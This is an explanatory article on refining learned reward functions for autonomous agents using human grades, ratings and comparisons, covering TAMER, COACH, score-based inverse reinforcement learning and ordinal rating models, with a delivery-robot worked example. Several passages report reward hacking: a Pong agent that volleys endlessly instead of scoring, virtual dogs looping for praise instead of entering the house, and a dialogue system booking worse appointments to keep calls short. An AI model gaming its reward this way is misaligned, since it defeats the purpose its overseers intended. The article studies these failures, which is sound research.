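# Using graded human feedback to refine the learned rewards of autonomous agents

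## Learned rewards and what a grade adds

Reinforcement learning trains an autonomous agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to receive more. An engineer usually writes the rule that sets the reward. For many tasks nobody knows how to write a good rule, so researchers have developed ways to learn one from people, who can demonstrate the task, choose between two attempts at it, or grade an attempt ("bad", "7 out of 10", "much better than the last one"). People can choose and grade without being able to do the task, which makes these kinds of feedback useful for correcting errors in a reward learned from demonstrations.

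### Policies, rewards and returns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat to introduce the vocabulary. The thermostat reads the room's temperature at regular steps and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The record of temperatures and switchings over one evening is a trajectory, and a short stretch of it is a segment. The reward function scores how good each step is, here giving 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The sum of the rewards over the trajectory is the return, which the agent tries to maximise. Many systems discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

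Few tasks have a reward that can be written in one line. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway. An engineer might award +1 whenever the difference in speed between the merging car and the car beside it shrinks, and −1 whenever it grows. This reward ignores the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the engineer has to add terms and tune them against one another. Poor tuning leads to reward misspecification, a mismatch between the reward used in training and what people want.

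A reward model is an estimate of the reward function, learned from human feedback. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe this as separating what the agent should achieve from how to achieve it: the person teaches the goal, and the agent learns how to reach it by reinforcement learning. The person does not have to comment on every step, since the reward model can score steps that nobody watched. The approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this does not hold for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging a bare answer can be as hard as working it out.

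### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations of a task and looks for a reward function that would explain them, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward to behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a common simplification for tasks such as driving. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which might include speed and distance to other cars, so the algorithm only has to find the weights. In a well-known application that Arora and Doshi recount, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

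One of the two limits of inverse reinforcement learning is that many rewards fit the same demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on the method, calls this problem degeneracy. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons for it. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change any decision. Two quite different rewards can also both make the observed behaviour the best available.

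More demonstrations do not remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which rewards remain possible after infinitely many demonstrations. Some of them differ only by potential shaping, which assigns every state a number Φ and adds to the reward of each step the discount factor γ times the Φ of the state reached, minus the Φ of the state left. Along a trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same and demonstrations of it cannot reveal whether the reward was shaped. The ambiguity is often harmless, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour, but it stops being harmless when the agent moves to a different environment, for instance from a simulator to a real street. The paper proves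 that if the reward may depend on where a step leads, rewards that agree in the first environment can differ almost without limit wherever the second one behaves differently.

The other limit is that people often cannot demonstrate what they want. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) collects evidence of this. Robot arms with many joints are hard to operate by hand. Demonstrations also reflect people's habits and biases. For example, some people act too cautiously or too boldly in risky situations, even when this works against them. The paper also cites work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, even a reward learned perfectly from their driving would be wrong for the car.

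### Choosing between two attempts

With comparisons, a person can teach an agent a task without demonstrating it. The person watches two segments of behaviour and says which is better, and an algorithm looks for a reward function consistent with the answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games. Raters compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds per answer on average. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across the simulated robotics tasks. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

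To get from choices to numbers, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R1 and R2 are the returns of the two segments, then

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R1 − R2))).

The probability that a person prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between the two segments' returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half, while the segment with the higher return has a probability of about 73% if the difference is 1 and about 95% if it is 3. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each segment. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even when the better segment is obvious.

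If a rater never makes a mistake, any number of comparisons reveals only the order of the returns. But if the rater errs in just the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the errors also carry information about the size of the differences. For example, a segment that wins 73% of the time must have a return about 1 higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of this sort constrain the reward more tightly than noiseless ones. The result is hard to exploit in practice because it requires many answers about the same pair and relies on human error having the assumed form. Asking the person how good the behaviour was is more direct.

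### Ratings and graded comparisons

A grade is any human judgement of behaviour that comes in degrees. A rating is a grade given to one behaviour on its own, such as "good" or 7 out of 10. A graded comparison is a judgement of how much better one behaviour is than another. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* with a household robot learning to dust. "I rate this execution 5 out of 10" is a rating, while "the way you used the duster was way better compared to the previous time" is a graded comparison because it refers to an earlier attempt. Both kinds of grade can apply to a single action, a segment or a whole trajectory.

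Ratings and comparisons are easy to confuse because raters may record both as a number from 1 to 5. In Lambert's textbook, a 4 on the rating scale means that a response is good, while a 4 on the comparison scale means that response B is somewhat better than response A, though both may be terrible.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) points out that a plain choice between two behaviours conveys at most one bit of information, and does not show how much better the winner was or whether either behaviour was any good. A person faced with two poor attempts can only call them equal. A three-level rating can convey up to about 1.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and the rater has to watch only one attempt to give it. A graded comparison shows how much better one behaviour was than the other, but like a plain choice it does not place either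 on an absolute scale.

The extra information in grades is useful only if people grade consistently, and the evidence on that is mixed. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores, especially for robot movement. Kharyal and colleagues point to later experiments in which people found rating less tiring than choosing and did better at the task. In their own study, raters also reported a low workload, but results varied widely between raters. These findings are compatible, because a rating may be easy to give and still mean different things from different people, or from the same person at different times.

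In practice, reward learning still relies mostly on comparisons. Developers of language models have long let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response, on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that the early projects reduced those marks to a simple choice before training the reward model. Some recent research uses more than comparisons. *MAVRL* (2026), for example, presents a method that learns one reward function from demonstrations, choices, ratings and decisions to stop the agent, all simulated.

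### The feedback loop

Refinement is a cycle that starts with a reward model, perhaps one learned from demonstrations. The agent trains on this model and then acts, producing new trajectories. A person grades some of them, an algorithm refits the reward model to all the grades so far, and the cycle repeats with the refitted model. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the version that uses plain choices instead of grades as four repeated phases: collecting trajectories, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy. Replacing choices with grades changes only what the person answers and how the algorithm fits the reward.

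Collecting grades repeatedly matters because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Grades given at the start cover only clumsy early attempts, so a reward model fitted to them has to extrapolate to everything the agent does later. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. This is a mild case of reward hacking, behaviour that scores highly on the reward while failing its purpose. When feedback continued throughout training, raters could mark such behaviour down as it appeared.

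### A delivery robot

A small example shows how much a few grades can do. A delivery robot travels along a pavement, and its reward has two features, speed and clearance from people, each scaled from 0 to 1:

reward = w1 × speed + w2 × clearance, with w1 + w2 = 1 and neither weight negative.

Since the weights sum to 1, finding the reward means finding w1. The robot has made three trips of equal length, so the average reward per step ranks them in the same order as the return. Demonstrations by people who steered the robot briskly suggested w1 = 0.7.

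| Trajectory | Speed | Clearance | Score for any w1 | Score at w1 = 0.7 | The person's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7·w1 | 0.69 | bad |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | good |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7·w1 | 0.41 | neutral |

The demonstrated weight ranks trip A first, so it favors hurrying and passing close to people. The person who watches the three trips disagrees, grading A bad, B good and C neutral.

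Kharyal and colleagues connect grades with rewards by requiring that a behaviour with a higher rating have a higher return. B is rated above C, so 0.6 > 0.9 − 0.7·w1, which means w1 > 3/7. C is rated above A, so 0.9 − 0.7·w1 > 0.2 + 0.7·w1, which means w1 < 1/2. The grades therefore put w1 between 3/7 and 1/2, or roughly 0.43 to 0.50, well below the demonstrated value of 0.7.

Now suppose the person had instead answered a single question, choosing B over A. Then 0.6 > 0.2 + 0.7·w1, so w1 could be anywhere from 0 to 4/7, a range eight times as wide as the one the grades allow. A is the best of the three trips only when w1 is above 4/7, so the answer shows that the demonstrations were misleading, but not which of the other two trips is best. For any w1 below 3/7 the best trip is C, so an agent retrained on this answer alone might start moving very slowly and keeping far away from everyone.

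Two well-chosen comparisons, B over C and C over A, would have given the same interval as the three grades. The advantage of grades grows with the number of trips. If a person sorts thirty trips evenly into bad, neutral and good, the grades order 300 pairs, though they leave the order within each group open. The simple rule uses only the order of the grades, so it would give the same inequalities if B were merely the least bad of three poor trips. It also assumes that the person never misgrades. Formal models of ratings relax that assumption, and methods for updating an earlier reward keep the demonstrations and weigh the new grades against them.

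The geometry predates the neural-network methods. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation*, da Silva, Costa and Lima (2006) replaced the demonstrator with an evaluator who cannot do the task but can tell which of two policies is better. Their weights also sum to 1, and each answer adds a linear constraint that narrows the range of possible weights. They tested the method on simulated rescue robots, with penalties for walking, passing through doors and using stairs that the evaluator weighted 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75. One of the robots could neither open doors nor climb stairs. Judgements narrow a reward only in the respects in which the compared behaviours differ, so three answers were enough to find that robot's best policy but left the estimated weights at about a third each, far from the evaluator's. A more capable robot that reused those weights performed worse than it could have.

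The delivery robot's next round of training raises the same difficulty. A trip with speed 0.75 and clearance 0.5 scores 0.5 + 0.25·w1. This is above B's 0.6 for every w1 between 3/7 and 1/2, so the retrained robot would choose that trip over B, the only one the person called good, even though nobody has graded a trip like it yet.

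## What a person is judging when they give a grade

The person who watched the delivery robot called trip B "good". That grade could describe the robot's latest move, an improvement on its usual driving, the trip as a whole, or how close the robot had come to the customer's door. The person could also have chosen the grade to teach the robot what to do rather than to measure anything. Each reading has its own learning rule, so the same grades can lead to quite different rewards.

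### Praise as ordinary reward

If an agent counts praise as positive reward and scolding as negative reward, and maximises the return, it can learn to collect praise instead of finishing its task. Suppose the robot's owner gives +1 for each step towards the door and −0.5 for each step away. Stepping back and then forward again earns 0.5, and the robot can repeat this indefinitely, whereas delivering the parcel ends the trip and the praise. At a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth forever gives a return of about 25. The owner would have to praise the final step about 25 times as strongly as the others before delivery gave a higher return. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle, or praise cycle.

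People create these loops readily. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked participants to train virtual dogs on a three-by-three grid to follow a path into a house without stepping in the garden. In one experiment, 39 people graded 24 isolated moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Feedback from 36 of them contained at least one praise cycle. On average, a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden would earn a dog 1.20. Thirty-five of the participants said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises, so they did not expect the scoldings to deter it.

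A further experiment tested whether people would notice the problem if they saw a dog exploit it. Each of 180 people trained one dog that really learned, and received a bonus that depended on how well it did afterwards. Some of the dogs maximised the sum of the feedback, while others treated each grade as evidence about which action was correct. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated grades as evidence consistently learned to enter the house. The others walked about collecting praise, and their trainers didn't cut the praise for intermediate steps to stop them. In simulations, every kind of learner learned the task from a fixed scheme that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished walking backwards, so the task itself was not too hard for these dogs.

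### Grades as messages

The dogs that learned the whole task used a rule based on communication. The learner considers every policy π\* that the teacher might have in mind and updates its beliefs with each grade:

P(π\* | all grades) ∝ P(π\*) × the product over all grades of P(grade | state, action, π\*).

The last term is a rater model. In the simplest version, the teacher praises an action that matches the target policy and punishes one that does not. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct. It treats praise only as evidence of which actions are correct, so it gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect more.

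Similarly, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that sends a message without imposing a loss on the recipient to be as effective as one that imposes a loss.

It is hard for a learner to know what a teacher's praise or punishment means. Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants by their pattern of feedback. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 graded the kind of tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised it for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern. A learner that expects praise to mean "correct move" would misunderstand the 16 who graded tiles.

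This reading also yields a policy instead of a reward. Inferring a reward from that policy requires inverse reinforcement learning, whose results are ambiguous. Ho and colleagues tried a learner that considered only policies optimal for some assignment of −1, 0 or +1 to the tiles. This reduced the candidates from 2,592 to 398, but people taught this learner less successfully than the one that considered them all.

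### The worth of the last action

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids praise cycles in a simpler way. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before pressing a button. If the grade includes the future, adding up future grades counts it twice. A TAMER agent therefore learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the grade for taking action a in situation s, and simply takes the action with the highest prediction:

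a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

After each grade h, the algorithm adjusts Ĥ in proportion to the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). It makes no adjustment when the trainer gives no grade, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Ĥ takes the place of Q\*(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on.

This rule would stop the delivery robot from stepping back from the door, since stepping back earns a scolding and the praise that follows doesn't count. The rule helps less when trainers praise every step on the path, because the predicted grade is then as high for walking away from the house as for walking towards it.

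TAMER's main advantage was speed. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. One of the automatic methods that Knox and Stone used for comparison cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Others cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

In Tetris a trainer has time to grade each move. In Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so a grade arrives after the car has already done something else. This is a small version of the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which actions earned a given reward or grade. Knox and Stone solved it with a distribution f of human reaction times. The share of a grade that goes to a step which began t1 seconds before the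 button press and ended t2 seconds before it is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t2 to x = t1.

For Mountain Car they spread each grade evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds before the press, which covers roughly three steps.

Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, so the same action would earn a lower grade later. They chose a learning algorithm that could follow such a change but did not test whether it happens.

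### Better than usual

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built the change in standards into the meaning of a grade. They proposed that a person judges an action against what the agent normally does. The quantity that captures this is the advantage,

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy π, and V^π(s) is the expected return if it follows π from the start.

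Suppose the delivery robot comes to a crowded doorway. It can push through the crowd, squeeze past at the edge or go round by another entrance, with returns of 0, 6 and 10 respectively. At first it pushes through 90% of the time and squeezes past 10% of the time, so V is 0.6 and squeezing past has an advantage of 5.4. After some training it goes round 90% of the time and squeezes past 10% of the time. V is then 9.6, so squeezing past has an advantage of −3.6 and going round has an advantage of 0.4. The person praises squeezing past at first and criticises it later, although neither the action nor the person's preferences have changed.

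MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the grade f to adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, without a reward model:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. If the grades equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve.

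COACH handles timing by applying each grade to the action taken a fixed delay earlier and, more weakly, to the actions before that. The right delay depends on the task. MacGlashan and colleagues used 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) reports success with just over a second. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the grades equal the advantage, even though earlier actions receive credit for later ones. As long as the agent follows its policy, the advantages of its later actions average zero, so adding them to an earlier action's grade adds noise without pushing the policy in a particular direction.

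COACH worked on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, the robot learned three of the five and failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. The trainer was an expert who knew what each algorithm needed, so the demonstration doesn't show how the two would compare if ordinary users did the training. But one of TAMER's failures follows from how it uses a grade. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large total. When the robot later stayed still correctly and received a single reward, it started to move, because that reward was smaller than predicted and so lowered Ĥ for staying. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

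If grades are read as advantages, they become outdated as the policy changes. COACH uses each grade only once, to adjust the policy that was graded, but a reward model refitted to all the grades so far mixes grades from different stages of training. At the doorway, these might include an early 5.4 for squeezing past and a late 0.4 for going round. If the algorithm treats the two grades as directly comparable, the robot learns that squeezing past is far better. To correct this, an engineer would have to add the policy's value at the time to each grade, which gives 5.4 + 0.6 = 6 for squeezing past and 0.4 + 9.6 = 10 for going round. In practice, nobody knows the policy's value exactly at each stage.

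Real trainers reduce their praise, but by less than the advantage predicts. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, 41 people graded a dog that improved and then performed perfectly for seven "days". The correct moves were by then the dog's habit, so their advantage was zero. Praise for the steps along the path fell steadily but was still about 0.43 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

### The return of a whole attempt

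A person who gives a trip 7 out of 10 has usually watched all of it. Score-based inverse reinforcement learning takes the score as an estimate of the trip's return. In the version by El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(s), so the score of trajectory i is

v_i = θ·μ_i + noise, where μ_i = Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t).

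The vector μ_i holds the discounted total of each feature over the trajectory. The algorithm uses ordinary linear regression to choose the θ that minimises the sum of squared errors (v_i − θ·μ_i)². Giving the agent the whole score as a reward at the end would not be equivalent. Two trips can finish at the same door with the same score after very different routes, so the score applies to the whole route rather than its last state.

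The regression also assigns credit to individual steps, even though nobody says which steps were good. If trips with more clearance consistently score higher than otherwise similar trips, the weight on clearance goes up, and every step with good clearance then earns more reward.

El Asri and colleagues tested this on randomly generated decision problems with 100 states. They simulated an imprecise judge by adding noise to the true return and rounding to a whole number on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent acted at random, so none of the trajectories was a useful demonstration, yet the learned policy approached the best one as the number of scored trajectories grew to 1,000. With 500 trajectories, two standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning matched it only if the demonstrator acted optimally in about 55% of the states for one method and about 80% for the other.

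They also applied the method to a telephone-style dialogue system for booking appointments. Users had rated 1,734 real dialogues from 1 to 10, and a statistical model of those ratings scored simulated dialogues for training. With 1,500 scored dialogues, the system's conversations averaged 4.8 turns, compared with 6.5 for a hand-written policy. Estimated satisfaction rose only from 8.27 to 8.45, and a measure of how well the chosen appointment suited both sides fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The learned reward penalized longer conversations, so the system booked less suitable appointments to keep them short.

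Rough scores are often good enough. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) describes a task of crossing terrain in a satellite image, for which a simulated judge scored 30 random routes. Even on a scale with only five levels, the learned policy achieved over 80% of the best possible value on average. The paper also proves that if the best routes under the true and learned rewards both fall within the range of the scored ones, the loss in value is at most twice the sum of the largest scoring error and the largest fitting error.

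The method does treat the scores as literal values. Suppose the person gives the delivery robot's trips A, B and C scores of 3, 8 and 5. Each trip lasted ten steps, and for simplicity there is no discounting. The regression gives speed a weight of 0.33 and clearance 0.62, which predict scores of 4.2, 5.7 and 6.2. The learned reward therefore ranks the slow trip C above B, the trip the person liked best. No choice of weights could reproduce the person's scores, because with these two features B's return is always about 9% above the average of the other two, while the person scored B at twice their average.

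The problem is that the regression assumes a score of 0 means a return of 0, but the person may use 0 for "dreadful". If the model can also add a constant, it fits all three scores exactly, and speed has 48% of the combined weight, within the range that the order of the grades implied. But because the three trips are equally long, they cannot show whether the constant reflects how the person uses the scale or a penalty of 4 on every step. The difference matters when the robot must choose between a long trip and a short one. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses scores from 0 to 10 to train a neural network, but requires only that a trajectory with a higher score have a higher return. Other methods estimate the boundaries between rating levels.

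### When credit cannot be assigned

Scores do not always determine how much reward each step should get. Burchfiel and colleagues point out that a reward with k features has a unique solution only if there are at least k trajectories whose feature totals are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If every trip combined speed and clearance in the same proportion, even a thousand scores could not separate their effects. The robot could try to produce more informative trips, but they prove that finding a policy with a chosen set of feature totals is computationally intractable in general. The alternative is to prefer rewards that use few features, which gives a definite answer but adds an assumption.

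Collecting more grades does not help if a person's grade isn't a sum over the steps of a trip. A person may grade a trip by its worst moment, so that one near miss with a child ruins it and a second makes no difference. A reward that adds up the steps cannot express this unless the description of each step also records whether a near miss has already happened.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, assigns credit without a reward model. The agent makes several attempts from the same starting state, and at a few points the judge compares what each attempt did from then on. An action's credit is the average result of these comparisons. The attempts are usually in different situations by then, so a second model predicts how much of the result is due to the situation, and the algorithm subtracts that amount. Across six simulated environments, learning a reward model from the same comparisons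 worked no better than this method, and it worked worse where rewards for individual steps explained the comparisons poorly. The method also needed only a tenth of the possible comparisons, as long as the judge compared every pair at the chosen points.

### Progress at each moment

Reward sketching avoids the problem of dividing up a score by asking for a judgement at every moment. Cabi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people watch videos of a robot arm handling objects and draw a curve of how close it was to completing the task. A neural network r then learned to predict the reward from the camera images. If the curve is clearly higher at moment q than at moment t of the same video, the training penalty is

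max(0, r(x_t) − r(x_q) + m),

where x_t and x_q are the images and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the network rates the later stage of the task higher by at least m. The network can then label recordings that nobody has annotated, and the robot can learn from those.

A sketched curve of progress shows where an attempt went wrong. If the arm lifts a block and drops it, the curve rises and falls, whereas a score of 3 out of 10 could describe many different attempts. But the person must be able to see progress, which is easier for stacking blocks than for a task whose result appears only at the end.

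The height of the curve measures how far the robot has got. If the agent is rewarded for height at every step, it collects more reward by staying where the curve is high. If the delivery robot receives 0.9 for every step beside the door and delivery ends the trip, it gets the most reward by waiting outside. Rewarding the change in height instead, as in potential shaping, removes the incentive to wait.

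### A mediocre step after worse ones

The readings differ most when a person praises a mediocre action because the agent used to do worse. MacGlashan and colleagues created this situation in an experiment where participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden tiles. Each dog behaved the same way in the first two rounds, either badly (straight across the forbidden tiles), acceptably (a detour) or well (the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the grades, from −50 to 50, that participants gave its first step.

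The same step received an average grade of +9.8 after bad behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Grades varied widely within each group, but the difference between the groups was statistically significant, so a fixed value for the step cannot explain both averages.

Squeezing past at the doorway is the delivery robot's version of that step. Praise for it has these effects under each reading:

| What the grade stands for | What the robot learns from "good" |
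|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Squeezing past pays, and so does coming back to do it again |
| Worth of the action (TAMER) | Squeezing past is a good choice at this doorway, until later grades lower the prediction |
| Advantage (COACH) | Squeezing past is better than its present habit |
| Return of the whole trip | Whatever features this trip had are worth more, wherever they occur |
| Progress | The robot is now closer to completing the delivery |
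| Message about the correct action | Squeezing past is what the person wants |

Only the advantage reading gets the meaning right. The message reading, in its simplest form, fails because it treats "better" as "correct". *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) suggests extending it to include what the teacher thinks the learner already knows, so that praise could mean a step in the right direction. Scoring whole trips doesn't avoid this problem if the person judges them against the robot's recent performance. El Asri and colleagues assume that scoring errors average zero, but a rater whose standards rise scores the early trips too generously and the later ones too harshly.

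The advantage does not fully explain people's grades in the dog experiment either. When the dog had already taken the detour twice, taking it again was no change in behaviour, so the advantage was about zero, yet people gave it an average grade of −18.3. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its past behaviour and partly against the standard they had been asked to teach.

An old grade can still be useful if the record shows what the robot was doing at the time. If the robot was still pushing through crowds when a person graded squeezing past as "good", the grade can be read as "better than pushing through", which remains true after the robot has learned to go around.

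## Learning a reward from ratings of single behaviours

A person who rates one trip "neutral" and another "good" thinks the second was better. The ratings don't show how much better, or whether the step from "neutral" to "good" is as large as the step from "bad" to "neutral". An algorithm that replaces "bad", "neutral" and "good" with 0, 1 and 2 and fits a reward to those numbers adds the assumption that the two steps are equal.

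Statisticians call such data ordinal. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out that a five-point scale could just as well be labelled 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, because only the order of the levels has meaning. But the choice of labels matters once an algorithm adds or averages them. Suppose one policy for the delivery robot earns two "neutral" ratings, while another earns one "bad" and one "good". If bad, neutral and good are labelled 0, 1 and 2, the policies tie. With 0, 1 and 5 the second policy has the higher average, and with 0, 4 and 5 the first does. Syiem and Velloso cite evidence that treating ordinal data as evenly spaced can create false differences, hide real ones and reverse which of two groups has the higher mean.

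### Numbers, thresholds or order

The simplest approach is to treat the ratings as numbers and fit them by regression. The person rated the delivery robot's trip A bad, B good and C neutral. If bad, neutral and good are labelled 0, 1 and 2, a regression with a constant term fits the ratings exactly and gives speed a weight of w1 = 0.476. With labels 0, 1 and 5, w1 is 0.492, and with 0, 4 and 5 it is 0.452, although the person's opinion of the trips is the same each time.

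A threshold model learns the spacing instead of assuming it. The rater perceives a trajectory's return with some error, and moves up a level whenever the perceived return crosses a threshold. *MAVRL* uses a standard version, the ordered logit. For K levels with thresholds ψ_1 < ψ_2 < … < ψ_(K−1), the probability that a trajectory with return R receives rating k is

P(k) = F(ψ_k − R) − F(ψ_(k−1) − R), where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)),

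with ψ_0 = −∞ and ψ_K = +∞. If the thresholds are 0 and 2, a trip with a return of 1 has a 46% chance of "neutral" and a 27% chance each of "bad" and "good". At a return of 3, the chance of "good" is 73%. The ordered probit, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives as the alternative, uses the normal distribution for F.

The overlap between levels shows where the thresholds are. If a rater calls very similar trips "neutral" half the time and "good" the other half, their return must be close to the threshold between those levels. As with the Bradley-Terry model of choices, the information about distances comes from the rater's inconsistency, so its accuracy depends on the assumed form of the errors. The thresholds have no fixed zero either, because adding 5 to every return and every threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Ratings of equally long trips therefore still cannot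 show whether each extra step should add or subtract reward.

*MAVRL* tested the ordered logit with simulated ratings on six tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. With 256 ratings and no other feedback, the agents scored 100 at balancing a pole on a cart, 99 at swinging up a two-link pendulum and 57 at landing a spacecraft. In three small grid worlds, with 64 ratings each, they scored between 41 and 60. The learned rewards reliably identified the goal but were imprecise elsewhere in the grid. When the researchers added demonstrations, choices and decisions to stop the agent, all six scores were above 93. The pole score stayed at 100 and the pendulum score fell from 99 to 98. The gains came in the spacecraft task and the grid worlds, where the agents also had more feedback in total.

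Threshold models suit short scales. According to *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023), when a scale has very many levels, the individual levels mean little and the model may have too many parameters to fit. Ratings from a 0-to-100 slider are therefore usually easier to treat as numbers.

The most cautious treatment uses only the order of the ratings. For the delivery robot, that order restricts w1 to between 3/7 and 1/2 (about 0.43 to 0.50), a range that includes all three regression estimates.

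### Rating-based reinforcement learning

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a threshold model into the training of a neural reward model. The rater watches one short segment at a time and picks one of n levels, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The reward model predicts a return R̂ for each segment σ, which the algorithm rescales so that the lowest predicted return among the rated segments X becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

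R̃(σ) = (R̂(σ) − min_X R̂) / (max_X R̂ − min_X R̂).

Next the algorithm sorts the segments by R̃ and sets the thresholds so that each level holds as many segments as the rater assigned to it. If the rater called 60 of 100 segments bad, 30 neutral and 10 good, the threshold b_1 goes halfway between the 60th and 61st lowest returns, and b_2 halfway between the 90th and 91st. The outer limits are b_0 = 0 and b_n = 1. Strict and lenient raters thus get different thresholds. Matching the proportions does not ensure that each level holds the right segments, so the remaining steps are meant to correct this.

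The probability that the rater gives segment σ the rating i is

Q_σ(i) = exp(−k (R̃ − b_i)(R̃ − b_(i+1))) / Σ_j exp(−k (R̃ − b_j)(R̃ − b_(j+1))).

The product (R̃ − b_i)(R̃ − b_(i+1)) is negative only if the return lies between the two thresholds, so the level that contains the return gets the highest probability. The constant k describes how consistent the rater is, with larger values for a more consistent rater. Finally, the reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss

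L = −Σ_σ log Q_σ(c_σ),

where c_σ is the rating that the person gave. The loss is large when the model considered that rating unlikely.

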